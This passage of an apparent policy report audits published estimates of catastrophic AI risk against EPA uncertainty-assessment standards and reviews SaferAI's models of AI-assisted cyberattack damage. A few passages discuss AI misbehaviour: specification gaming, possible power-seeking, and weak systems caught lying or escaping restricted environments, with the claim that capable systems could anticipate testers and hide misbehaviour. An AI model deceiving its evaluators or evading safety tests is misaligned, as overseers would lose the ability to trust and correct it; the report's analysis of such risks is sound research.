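Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement that aims to direct resources to where they do the most good, compared with 14% of the people invited. The definition of ties is broad and includes anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or existential risk. Staff of top AI companies made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of respondents.

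The institute corrects for this by giving more weight to under-represented groups. Weighting reduces the share with ties to effective altruism to 12% and raises the share from top AI companies to 16%. Weighting made no meaningful difference to the main results of the first three waves, but those waves asked about AI progress, science and adoption. Ties to effective altruism might matter more for a question about catastrophe. If people with such ties gave an average risk of 20% and everyone else gave 5%, the overall average would be 9.2% if those with ties made up 28% of the group, as they do before weighting, and 7.1% if they made up 14%, as they do among those invited. The institute should compare the weighted and unweighted results for Wave 9, which asked about catastrophe.

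Weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences, such as how alarmed a computer scientist without those ties already was. It is also hard to tell who was still answering by Wave 9. The number of experts who completed a survey fell 23% between the first and second waves, and another 4% between the second and third.

The panel may not be the best group to ask about catastrophe. In the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, a member of the project said that the institute usually studies risk in separate projects so that it can bring in people with detailed knowledge of the particular risk. He added that the panel would still get some risk questions.

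Carlsmith had no invitation list to disclose, but he serves the same purpose by warning that he and his contacts are heavily selected for concern about AI risk. He counts himself because he chose to write the report and to work on existential risk at Open Philanthropy. He expects this selection to distort his thinking in ways that are hard to correct, and says he tried to allow for it "hazily" in his probabilities, but not by how much. If he had given a figure before and after the adjustment, readers who disagreed with the size of the adjustment could have substituted their own.

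Open Philanthropy invited Carlsmith's reviewers, so the range of their answers partly depends on whom it chose. That choice also affects the MTAIR model. For the tournament, Hadshar reports how many people answered but not how the institute found its AI experts, how many declined or what it paid them. An auditor should look for these details in the institute's full tournament report.

### Why selection matters more than numbers

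EPA's task force says that an elicitation should cover the range of credible scientific views, however common each view is, and that analysts should not treat the results as a random sample. It quotes Keith's warning that the share of experts who hold a view is "not proportional to the probability of that view being correct".

This is a problem for anyone who reports a median. If 14 of 30 experts put the risk at 1% and 16 put it at 10%, the median is 10%. Replacing two of the 16 with sceptics who answered 1% would lower the median to 1%, but the mean would fall only from 5.8% to 5.2%. Real answers are more spread out than this, but the tournament had only about 30 AI experts, so its median could have been different if a few other people had accepted the invitation.

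The elicitations EPA's task force discusses are usually small. In an informal survey of 38 studies, nearly 60% used six to eight experts and none used more than 24. US agencies also have a legal reason to keep panels small, since they generally need approval from the White House budget office to survey more than nine outsiders. The task force prefers to interview each expert in person, whereas the AI panel's median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey of five or six questions, or about eight minutes on each. The AI panel covers far more people, but a long interview gives the analyst a better chance of noticing that someone has misread the question.

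### What the organisers should disclose

Peer reviewers, in EPA's view, should examine how an elicitation was run and not second-guess the experts' answers. They can do this only if the organisers publish enough about the process. The task force's advice covers seven items:

- **Selection:** who chose the experts, by what criteria, and who declined.
- **Credentials:** each expert's field and employer, and how well the group meets the criteria.
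- **Conflicts of interest:** any concerns, and what the organisers did about them.
- **Training:** what the experts learned beforehand about the subject, probability and common biases.
- **Question protocol:** the exact questions, definitions and background material.
- **Recorded reasoning:** why the experts disagreed, and how their views changed.
- **Attribution:** whether readers can connect an answer to a name.

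The task force considers it necessary to choose experts who have no conflict of interest and do not appear biased. Applied strictly, this requirement would exclude many of the people who know most about AI. Employees of AI companies may own shares that would lose value if governments restricted the technology. Safety researchers may depend on grants from funders who consider the risk high. Excluding both groups would lose a lot of knowledge, so for AI it seems better to disclose experts' interests and show whether they affect the answers.

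Experts should probably be asked about their employment, shareholdings, grants and published positions, not just whether they are biased. The task force cites research showing that people tend to see their own personal connection to an issue as a source of insight, but other people's as a source of bias. Experts would find it harder to be too generous to themselves when answering the more specific questions.

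Funders need to be disclosed too. Open Philanthropy employed Carlsmith, invited his reviewers and, with Craig Falls, funded the panel, as Murphy and colleagues state on their first page. These estimates therefore share a source of money, though this is no evidence that Open Philanthropy influenced any forecast. Funders did affect the choice of questions in the tournament. Hadshar reports that the institute left catastrophic risk from pathogens out of the main tournament, and asked about it in a separate survey afterwards, because funders worried about spreading dangerous information.

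The panel pays experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys, or about $167 per survey. At the median time of 44 minutes, that is roughly $227 an hour. Superforecasters receive half as much per survey and take about twice as long, so they earn about $56 an hour. The true rates are probably lower, because the survey timer stops when people leave the page to look something up. The institute also awards prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations. It keeps the criteria for judging explanations secret so that participants can't write to please the judges, but it could publish them once the project ends.

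Training is easy to overlook because the results don't show its effect. EPA's task force summarises 21 studies in which people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer. The answer should have fallen outside the range 2% of the time, but fell outside it between 5% and 55% of the time. Detailed feedback on practice questions significantly improved people's probabilities for separate events, but barely improved their ranges. The panel gives its members historical figures and background for each question, which inform them about the subject but don't give them practice with probabilities.

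The table applies the seven items to the five estimates. It leaves an item unmarked where Hadshar's summary of the tournament does not give enough information to mark it.

| Item | Carlsmith | MTAIR model (Carlsmith's reviewers) | Bates | Tournament | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Met | Not met but achievable, by giving the criteria and refusals | Not met but achievable | Unmarked | Met |
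| Credentials | Met | Met for the ten named reviewers | Not met but achievable | Met for superforecasters; unmarked for AI experts | Met, for the group as a whole |
| Conflicts of interest | Met | Not met but achievable | Not met but achievable | Unmarked | Met for employers and funders; not met but achievable for financial interests |
| Training | Does not apply | Not met but achievable | Not met but achievable | Unmarked | Met for background; not met but achievable for probability |
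| Question protocol | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Recorded reasoning | Met | Met | Not met but achievable | Met, through team summaries | Met, through summaries |
| Attribution | Named | Ten named, two anonymous | Anonymous | Anonymous | Results by group |

Bates has the most gaps, but a few extra survey questions would fill most of them. Carlsmith does well partly because, as the sole author, he had only himself to describe.

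### Names or anonymity

Researchers who run elicitations disagree about whether to attach names to answers. The argument for anonymity, as EPA's task force presents it, is that experts may not answer honestly, or at all, if they might have to defend a view that is unusual or conflicts with their employer's position. This concern applies to AI, since an employee who privately puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% has good reason not to want a newspaper to print that figure beside the company's name.

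Roger Cooke, who has worked on elicitation methods for decades, argues that each judgement should carry the expert's name because science requires accountability. Readers can also use the name to look up the expert's interests and earlier statements. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance, experts should be willing to be publicly identified with their judgements.

Carlsmith's two anonymous reviewers both gave totals below the median of the ten named ones. This is only weak evidence that anonymity affects estimates, because with two people the difference could easily be chance.

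The task force recommends a compromise in which the organisers publish the experts' names and employers, may keep individual answers anonymous, and hold a full record in case an auditor or peer reviewer needs it. None of the AI estimates with many contributors clearly does all of this. The body of Murphy and colleagues' paper, for instance, lists institutions and counts of people but doesn't name the panel's members.

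Under this compromise, readers still can't see whether people with a stake in the outcome answered differently. The institute could show this without exposing anyone by publishing a separate median for the 20 industry experts, out of 76 on the panel, who work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. It has already compared broader groups. According to *Introducing LEAP*, only 32 of 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists showed a statistically significant difference. That is 7.8%, not far above the 5% expected by chance. Those questions concerned AI progress, however, and a person's employer might matter more when the question is whether the employer's product could kill people.

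The task force's compromise, with these group medians added, is probably the best arrangement for a figure that a government might act on. Full attribution would tell readers more about each expert, but it might drive away the company employees who have the best information.

### Weighting experts by past performance

None of the estimates with several contributors weights them by accuracy, though the panel's weights do correct for who responded. Cooke proposed a way to weight experts by accuracy in 1991. The analyst also asks them "seed" questions from the same field, whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn, and gives more weight to the experts who do better on these.

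EPA's task force describes two measures of performance. Calibration is whether the truth falls inside an expert's ranges as often as it should. Informativeness is how narrow the ranges are. Suppose three experts each give 90% ranges for ten seed questions. The first captures the truth nine times with fairly narrow ranges. The second captures it four times, which would happen only about once in 7,000 if each range had a 90% chance of containing the truth. The third also captures it nine times, but with ranges too wide to be of much use.

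The analyst might give these experts weights of 75%, 0% and 25%. If the experts put the risk of some disaster at 1%, 20% and 5%, the weighted average is 2.0%, while the simple average is 8.7%. These weights are illustrative, since Cooke's method calculates the actual weights from the scores.

Cooke found that performance weighting did better than both equal weights and weights based on how often other researchers cite an expert. But its success depends on clear seed questions that are closely related to the real one, and these can take a long time to write. Clemen and Winkler reviewed the evidence in 1999 and found that simple averages tend to perform quite well. The task force does not require performance weighting, so omitting it does not lower an estimate's mark.

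None of the five headline figures uses Cooke's method. Superforecasters have passed a cruder version of its test, since most of them earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament. Asking only superforecasters amounts to giving them a weight of one and everyone else a weight of zero, based mainly on how accurately they answered questions about world politics.

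The Persuasion Tournament came closer by publishing separate medians for the fifth of each group that best predicted other participants' forecasts. The median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the 16 superforecasters in that fifth and 0.38% among all superforecasters. For an AI catastrophe by 2100, the median was 3% among the five top-scoring AI experts and 12% among all AI experts.

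However, these scores measure agreement with other people's opinions, not with events. Hadshar points out that superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting what superforecasters would say. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they might have scored well without knowing more about AI.

The panel could eventually do better, because it asks questions that resolve within months as well as ones that resolve decades from now. Murphy and colleagues plan to compare the views of its most accurate members with everyone else's. Accuracy on the early questions may not carry over to forecasts of a catastrophe by 2100, since a person could predict AI's scores on mathematics tests very well and still have no special insight into how governments would respond to a dangerous system. If the institute published each member's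 accuracy scores under the same code name as their forecasts, outsiders could weight members differently and see how much the median changes.

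## Which conditions cannot be met for an unprecedented event

So far in the audit, no estimate has been marked "cannot be met", because someone could fill every gap, for instance by publishing a random seed or asking experts about their shareholdings. Five requirements look harder to meet: data that represent the population under study, input distributions that fit observations, a separation of variability from uncertainty, a check of the result against what happens, and proof that no route to catastrophe is missing.

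### Representative data

EPA defines a sample as representative to the degree that it is characteristic of the population about which the assessor draws conclusions. If that population is AI experts, better sampling would make the sample more representative. But the probability of catastrophe concerns societies that have built very powerful AI, and there is no population of those to sample.

An assessor might look instead for a reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to learn from. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that similarity is a matter of degree. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers an insurer uses, but they are still accurate enough to set a premium. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial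 revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Laplace's rule of succession shows how much an estimate can depend on what we count as a trial. If something has happened s times in n trials, the rule puts the chance of it happening next time at (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2). If we count 20 transformative technologies so far, none of which wiped out humanity, the chance that the next one does is 1 in 22, or 4.5%. If we instead count 300,000 years of human existence, the chance of extinction in the 74 years to 2100 is about 0.025%. The first estimate is about 180 times the second, though both use the fact that humanity has never died out. That fact is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be around to record an extinction.

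No amount of work could produce a representative record, but an author can still satisfy condition 2 by admitting this.

### Fit to observations

Under Principle 12, assessors should discuss goodness-of-fit statistics, which measure how closely a curve matches the data behind it. Anyone could calculate one for the MTAIR model, for example by using the answers to premise 5 (that nearly everyone loses power) from the nine reviewers who gave a number for every premise. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the share of answers below any given value and the share the curve predicts. For these answers and a curve of the MTAIR type, it is 0.17, well below the roughly 0.27 needed to reject the curve.

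But a flat line that makes every probability from 0% to 100% equally likely also has a gap of 0.17. The MTAIR curve looks very different, with peaks near both ends, but nine answers are too few to distinguish the two shapes. EPA warns that such tests are not very sensitive with small samples and are best for ruling out bad fits. The authors could therefore supply the statistic, but readers would learn little from it, and the probabilities cannot be tested against observed catastrophes.

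### Variability without a population

The requirement to separate variability from uncertainty is easy to meet for a single event. The whole spread of answers is uncertainty, so an author only has to label it that way.

Variability would matter in a model with many AI developers, because developers differ in how careful they are. Suppose 19 developers each have a 0.5% chance of ever deploying a dangerous system, and one careless developer has a 20% chance. The chance that at least one of them deploys one is 27%. Without the careless developer, it would be 9%. A regulator would want to know about this difference, which an average across developers would hide.

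### Checking the result against outcomes

None of the eight conditions requires comparing estimates with outcomes, though EPA lists verification studies and field tests among the things to consider when choosing a model. Carlsmith chose 2070 as his deadline partly because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see his claims confirmed or falsified.

Survival would confirm very little, however. In the Persuasion Tournament, the median forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. If no such extinction happens, the superforecasters will have given the actual outcome a probability of 99.62%, and the experts 97%. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the outcome favours one forecast over the other, is

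0.9962 ÷ 0.97 = 1.03

Someone who started with even odds between the two forecasts would end up 50.7% confident in the lower one. To reach odds of 20 to 1, they would need to see about 113 independent worlds all survive.

If AI causes extinction, the ratio is 3 ÷ 0.38, or 7.9, in favour of the experts, but no one would score the forecasts, even if a few thousand people survived, as the tournament's definition of extinction allows. The table compares this with two less extreme outcomes.

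| Forecasts compared | Ratio favouring the lower forecast if the event does not happen | Ratio favouring the higher forecast if it does | Could anyone score them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100: 0.38% and 3% | 1.03 | 7.9 | Only if it does not happen |
| More than 10% of people die by 2100: 2.13% and 12% | 1.11 | 5.6 | Probably |
| AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050: 35% and 62% | 1.71 | 1.77 | Yes |

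The last row uses the expert panel's medians for the public and for experts.

Many ordinary risk figures are also hard to confirm. In a town of 10,000 people, a lifetime cancer risk of one in 100,000 would produce 0.1 extra cases on average, which nobody could detect among the thousands of other cancers. The difference is that pollution assessors can test parts of the calculation, such as the pollutant's concentration in the water or its effect on laboratory animals.

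### Proving that no route is missing

Authors can make a list of routes to catastrophe logically complete by ending it with "any other route." They then have to assign a probability to routes they haven't thought of and so can hardly have studied.

Carlsmith treats his result as a lower bound and mentions that developers might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or that systems lacking one or more of the three APS properties might seek power. He also has a doubt that would favor a lower estimate. His argument feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he expects such visions of the future to be wrong in general, often in ways nobody discussed.

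An aggregate of forecasts doesn't explicitly list the routes to catastrophe, but each forecaster still has to imagine them. Narayanan and Kapoor add that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong.

This problem is worse for low estimates. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an analysis is fundamentally mistaken, in which case the risk could be anything from 0% to 100%. An estimate of 5% then becomes a range from 4.5% to 14.5%. An estimate of 0.38% becomes a range from 0.34% to 10.3%, so the result depends almost entirely on the risk if the analysis is wrong. Anyone defending a very low figure has to argue either that such an error is very unlikely or that the risk would probably still be low if the error had been made.

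### What EPA's wording allows

EPA wrote its rules recognising that exposure assessors rarely have complete and directly representative data, and that their inferences are then "inherently subjective". It accepts expert judgement, and acknowledges in principle 10 that nobody can characterise every uncertainty. The table compares what EPA asks for with the stronger requirement a sceptic might have in mind.

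| Subject | What EPA asks for | Mark for that | Stronger requirement | Mark for that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative data | Discuss how well the data represent the population | Met, or not met but achievable | A record of comparable cases | Cannot be met |
| Goodness of fit | Discuss the fit statistics | Not met but achievable for the MTAIR curves | Fit to observed catastrophes | Cannot be met |
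| Variability and uncertainty | Separate them where possible | Met, or not met but achievable by relabelling | A measured spread across many such events | Does not apply |
| Outcomes | Consider verification studies when choosing a model | Not met but achievable for parts of a model | A check of the final probability | Cannot be met |
| Missing routes | Disclose what the analysis leaves out | Met by Carlsmith; not met but achievable for the others | Proof that nothing is missing | Cannot be met |

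On a literal reading, an honest author could meet EPA's conditions on all five subjects. But EPA also requires adequate data and credible assumptions, without the qualifier "where possible". The AI catastrophe estimates are weakest on this requirement, and their best-known critics focus on it.

### The case against using these numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the idea that if a government restricts what people may do, it owes them reasons they couldn't reasonably reject, particularly when the burden is heavy and falls on some people more than others. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would hurt people and companies that rely on open models. A probability can support a ban like this only if the forecaster can explain where it came from.

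Narayanan and Kapoor know of three ways to justify a risk estimate to a sceptic. A forecaster can count past cases, but AI extinction has no suitable reference class. A forecaster can also deduce the risk from a trusted theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. An AI estimate would need a comparable theory of technological progress and government, and none exists. Finally, a forecaster can rely on judgement, but AI experts' judgements vary widely. In one forecasting tournament, the middle half of their forecasts for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written explanations and found speculation rather than quantitative models.

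These differences could greatly affect policy. With eight billion people alive, a 1% risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, while a 0.01% risk means 800,000. An agency weighing costs against benefits might approve drastic measures if it used the first estimate and reject them if it used the second, though nobody can show which is more accurate.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a forecaster's track record can help. In their thought experiment, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and a second knows it too but never forecasts below 1%. They calculate that under a logarithmic scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to have a 95% chance of detecting that the first is better.

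That number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, most of which concern fairly likely events. If both answered the same questions, and all the events had true probabilities below 1%, about 1,500 questions would be enough. That is nearly nine times as many as the tournament asked, but a long-running panel could ask that many. The results still would not show whether people who are good at judging other rare events are also good at judging AI risk.

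They also argue that forecasters have an incentive to exaggerate, because a logarithmic score has no limit on the penalty for giving 0% to something that happens. They specify in a footnote that a forecaster who is unsure should report the mean of the possible values, even though the median might better reflect what the forecaster believes. But the mean is the right answer for a single event, as the toy case with six premises showed, so this incentive doesn't inflate the estimate.

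A reader's comment under the essay raises a more serious difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how they can be confident about that if the risk is too uncertain to estimate. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asks whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

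Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. This is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence about the size of the risk. A minister who calls the risk "negligible" is also making an estimate, and a vaguer one. Numbers can also mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the risk at only 15%.

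Decision makers can also use forecasts without relying on their exact values. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), compares AI forecasts to the scenarios that defence planners use. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues add that a 20% forecast gives decision makers little information unless they also know how their own choices would change it.

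Narayanan and Kapoor say their objection is empirical, so better evidence could in theory overcome it, and they do not object to forecasting as an academic activity. Their case seems strong against multiplying 3% by eight billion lives to justify an expensive ban, but it is much weaker against using the same forecasts to decide what to investigate or prepare for, which is closer to the screening stage in EPA's tiered approach.

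### Surrogate evidence

When assessors can't get the data they want, principle 4 allows them to use surrogate data, meaning data about something similar, if they can justify it. EPA says this might be reasonable for quantities such as body weight, time spent in the shower and food consumption. The assessor must ask how the surrogate differs from the actual case, which way it is likely to be biased, and whether the bias can be corrected. EPA also advises collecting at least a little data on the actual case as a check.

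A biased surrogate can still be useful if the direction of the bias is clear. Measurements of arsenic in the air near smelters would almost certainly overstate the average American's exposure, but they can help an assessor describe the high end of exposure. EPA warns against assuming the direction of a bias without support.

Today's AI systems are the obvious surrogate for more powerful ones. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) found strong evidence of specification gaming, in which a system achieves the goal its designers wrote down but not the one they meant. In a boat-racing game, for example, an AI agent went round in circles hitting targets, repeatedly catching fire, because hitting targets earned more points than finishing the race. A real health-care system used past spending to judge how ill patients were. It rated Black patients as healthier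 than equally ill white patients because less money had been spent on their care.

In a 2023 review, Hadshar found no public example of a misaligned AI system seeking power. The review covers much weaker systems than today's, so its finding can't be used to describe current AI. The finding was hard to interpret even in 2023, because the lack of examples might have meant that AI systems don't tend to seek power, or only that the systems of the day could not yet pursue goals consistently. The direction of the bias is therefore unclear, and this surrogate cannot give an upper or lower limit as the smelter data can.

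### How the tournament's short-range forecasts turned out

Another possible surrogate is accuracy on short-range questions, which would stand in for accuracy about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe existential risk as a subject with slow feedback and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". The post *Is it so much to ask* cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser, who found no good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones.

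In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published its first check of the tournament's forecasts, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025. Those 38 covered subjects including AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and biological weapons.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that anyone who uses the risk estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because trained forecasters usually outperform domain experts, but this result counts against their suggestion. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed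 to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to what actually happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
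| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results clearly aren't independent, because general progress in AI affected all of them, so we can't simply multiply their likelihood ratios. Doing so would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, while using only the two averages gives 2.5 to 1. This is still much stronger evidence than the ratio of 1.03 that survival to 2100 would provide, although it concerns the speed of AI progress and not the danger.

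The experts' advantage on AI may have come from expecting every technology to advance quickly, rather than from being better informed about AI. The same expectation would explain why they did worse on two climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts also made a larger overestimate than superforecasters of how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air.

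The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on 38 questions and found no consistent difference between the groups' estimates of long-term risk. An auditor therefore can't use accuracy on those questions to choose between the estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

More questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% probability and experts gave it 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

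### Which of Carlsmith's premises the world will test

A premise model offers better surrogates than a direct forecast, because people can observe some of the steps before any catastrophe happens.

| Premise | What people can observe before a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible and affordable | The systems themselves |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | What companies and governments build and buy |
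| 3. Much harder to build safe ones | Test results and misbehaviour in weaker systems, which are hard to interpret |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | The damage, if it comes well before humanity loses power |
| 5. Roughly everyone loses power | Only how people cope with smaller failures |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | Nothing that would settle it, since it is largely a value judgement |

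The evidence on premises 1 and 2 has already changed a lot since 2021. Premise 3 is harder to test because of what Carlsmith calls warning shots, cases where people catch a fairly weak system lying, breaking out of a restricted environment or gaining access it shouldn't have. He expects such cases to alert researchers, but also to become rarer as systems improve, whether or not the problem has been solved. A more capable system can better predict what its testers are looking for and which misbehaviour they would notice. Training a system not to lie may also teach it to tell only lies that nobody detects.

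The effect on the estimate can be large. Start with Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3, and suppose that a system passes a set of safety tests 90% of the time if safe systems are easy to build. If they are hard to build, a weak system might pass only 30% of the time, because it gives itself away. A pass then lowers the 40% to

(0.4 × 0.3) ÷ (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 18%

A more capable system might pass 80% of the time even if safe systems are hard to build. The same clean result would then lower the 40% estimate only to 37%. Good test results are therefore least informative for the systems that matter most, unless researchers can look inside them and identify their goals.

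There may also be less warning than Premise 4 suggests. If AI abilities improve very quickly, little time may pass between the first seriously damaging failure and a permanent loss of control, and a silent takeover might cause little visible harm beforehand.

For premise 5, the best available surrogate is how well people contain smaller failures. If each failure costing $1 trillion had a 40% chance of ending in permanent disempowerment, people would contain five in a row only about 8% of the time, so five successes would be good evidence that 40% is too high. But the early failures will probably involve weaker systems, and the record can only contain successes, because an uncontained failure would be the catastrophe itself.

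## Building an estimate to these rules

The work on AI risk that comes closest to meeting EPA's standards is a set of nine models published in December 2025 by SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. They estimate the damage that criminals and hostile states could do with AI-assisted cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Annual damage in dollars is much easier to estimate than the chance that humanity loses power, so the models show how closely an estimate can follow the standards when some data exist.

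### SaferAI's six steps

**Choosing scenarios.** Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a method of attack. The attackers range from hobbyists to the most capable states. Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations in their example lists. With advice from four cybersecurity experts, SaferAI narrowed these to nine, favouring attacks that are already common and that AI seemed likely to help with.

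**Decomposing them.** The expected annual damage in a scenario is

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself a chain of probabilities, like Carlsmith's estimate. Its steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 objectives, such as getting into a network or moving between machines.

**Setting a baseline.** SaferAI first estimated every factor for a world where attackers get no useful help from AI, using figures from police, government agencies and security companies. An expert reviewed each model. To test one reviewer, SaferAI falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent him, and he objected to all three. Testing one reviewer proves little, but the test is easy and any author could copy it.

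**Picking indicators.** SaferAI chose two of more than 20 sets of AI test tasks as its indicators. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. Neither measures how well an AI deceives people, although some of the scenarios depend on phishing.

**Estimating the added risk.** Experts then estimate each factor, assuming that a given task is the hardest one the attackers' AI can do. They repeat this for five tasks of increasing difficulty, which links test scores to risk.

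**Combining the answers.** The last step is a Monte Carlo analysis. The table shows the arithmetic for one draw, with invented numbers.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 times | 14% |
| Attempts per attacker | 20 | 30 | 1.5 times | 32% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 times | 37% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 | 1.25 times | 17% |
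| Expected annual damage | $20 million | $72 million | 3.6 times | 100% |

The last column uses Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Because the factors multiply, each factor's share is the logarithm of its increase divided by the logarithm of the total increase.

### How the experts gave their answers

SaferAI followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers as a group and revise them privately. The organisers then combine the revised answers. Superforecasters ran the discussion.

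For each factor, experts gave a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values (a three-point estimate). They also stated how confident they were that the true value lay between those limits. Bates's survey did not let respondents give such ranges.

A best guess can be far from the mean. For quantities with no natural upper limit, SaferAI fits a curve whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

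If the fitted limits are 5 and 95 attacks a year and the best guess is 20, the mean is (5 + 80 + 95) ÷ 6 = 30. An analyst who used only the best guess would understate the mean by a third.

The simulation picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that person's curves. This keeps each expert's answers together, which neither Bates's spreadsheet nor the MTAIR model does.

SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine accepted. They estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, which has ten factors. Each expert had to give 50 sets of answers, one for each factor at each of five levels of difficulty. According to SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

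For the other eight, SaferAI prompted an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

### What the models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage above the baseline. An AI that could do every task in both benchmarks would raise it further. AI has improved a lot since late 2025, so the results for this more capable AI are probably the better guide to today's risk. The largest increase at the 2025 level was for amateur phishing, which the benchmarks don't test. No single factor drove the increase across the scenarios.

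Expected damage fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues point to a flaw in the answers, which often had narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. In the example above, narrowing the limits to 10 and 40 cuts the mean from 30 to about 22, even though the best guess stays at 20. The two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI hinders attackers.

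Both human experts and AI-simulated experts made estimates for the ransomware scenario. The AI's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimates of the total increase in risk were much larger, in places more than ten times the AI's. If the AI's estimates are as far below what human experts would give in the other eight scenarios, those totals are too low.

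The humans also made mistakes. For a factor that AI was supposed to increase, one gave a value only a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the contradiction. Another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

### Marking SaferAI's models

| Condition | Mark |
|---|---|
| 1. Endpoint | Met |
| 2. Documentation | Met for the method and the small-business ransomware model; not met but achievable for the other eight, by releasing them in full as SaferAI has promised |
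| 3. Sensitivity | Met |
| 4. Dependence | Met for discussing it; not met but achievable for including links between factors and showing their effect |
| 5. Distributions | Met |
| 6. Stability | Not met but achievable, by reporting the number of draws and comparing repeat runs beside the main results |
| 7. Point estimate | Not met but achievable, by setting the product of the best guesses beside the simulated mean |
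| 8. Exposure and toxicity | Does not apply |

These marks are not much higher than those of the five catastrophe estimates. SaferAI's models do better mainly on what EPA calls adequate supporting data. Dollars of damage can be counted, the baseline rests partly on records of past attacks, and the benchmark scores can be updated whenever a new AI appears. People would also notice if the models were wrong. If one predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures stay flat, SaferAI will have to revise it.

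SaferAI has not yet checked the models against real incidents. Doing so would be difficult because AI and defences are improving at the same time, and incident reports seldom show how much AI helped. Murray and colleagues suggest registering predictions before controlled trials that compare people's performance with and without AI.

Even a successful check would not show how likely extreme losses are, because the curves describe uncertainty about average damage. An average of $1 billion a year could mean $1 billion every year or $100 billion once a century. SaferAI's method paper says the method will support claims about the probability that annual damage exceeds some amount, which these curves cannot do. The paper recommends modelling extreme losses separately.

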